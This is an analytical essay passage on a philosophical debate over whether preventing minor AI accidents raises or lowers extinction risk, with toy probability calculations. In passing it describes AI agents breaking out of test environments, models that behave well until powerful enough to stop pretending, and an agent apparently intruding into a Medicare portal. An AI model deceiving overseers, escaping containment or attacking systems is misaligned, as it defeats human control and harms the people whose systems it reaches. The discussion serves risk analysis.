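*AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, the world may ban it, the AI may have goals that don't conflict with human survival, or people may be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. If preventing small accidents lowered the chance of a ban from 50% to 40%, the chance of destruction would rise to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

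But work on preventing accidents may also teach people how to control more dangerous systems. If that work raises the chance of detecting and disabling them from 50% to 60%, the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, slightly lower than before. The argument therefore depends on whether prevention does more to reduce alarm or to increase knowledge, which we can't determine from invented figures.

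In a published reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred count this learning as an advantage of preventing accidents, arguing that preventing minor ones gives insight into preventing catastrophic ones. Texas City shows that this depends on the type of accident. BP could have learned a great deal from the tower's abnormal startups, but preventing sprained ankles would have taught it nothing about explosions. Similarly, stopping an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment probably teaches engineers something about containing a stronger agent, while filtering rude replies from a chatbot probably doesn't.

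Sterri and Skjelbred find the argument that prevention can backfire intuitively appealing but doubt that anyone could rely on accidents to produce a ban. The accident would have to be alarming enough to unite governments without doing irreparable damage. Companies that profit from AI could describe a smaller accident as a fixable technical fault. The most dangerous models might also behave well until they are powerful enough to stop pretending, in which case there would be no warning. They also suggest that it would be wrong to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary.

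Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne responded that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense of standing by when one could be expected to help. They want people to put more effort into getting policy changed after an accident. This response answers much of the ethical objection, but it also weakens the original argument, because a safety engineer who accepts the response would still try to save the city. The engineer would also have a practical reason to try, because, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, people who have done nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to persuade anyone when they use it to argue for safety.

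*AI Survival Stories* also suggests that people who want to use accidents in this way may prefer holding developers liable for harm to requiring a licence before release, because liability is less likely to prevent the accidents. But supporters of the self-limiting argument favour liability because they expect it to make accidents rarer. Fewer accidents would mean fewer warnings, and any extra warnings would come from harm that liability was supposed to prevent.

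A developer can sometimes prevent the harm and still warn others. If OpenAI had stopped its agent halfway into the Medicare portal and published what the agent was trying to do, the portal would have been safe and other developers could have checked their own agents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that a near miss might be enough to cause a ban. But people will usually find an attack that was stopped less alarming than one that succeeded, especially if they hear about it only from a company that also wants to show that its safeguards work.
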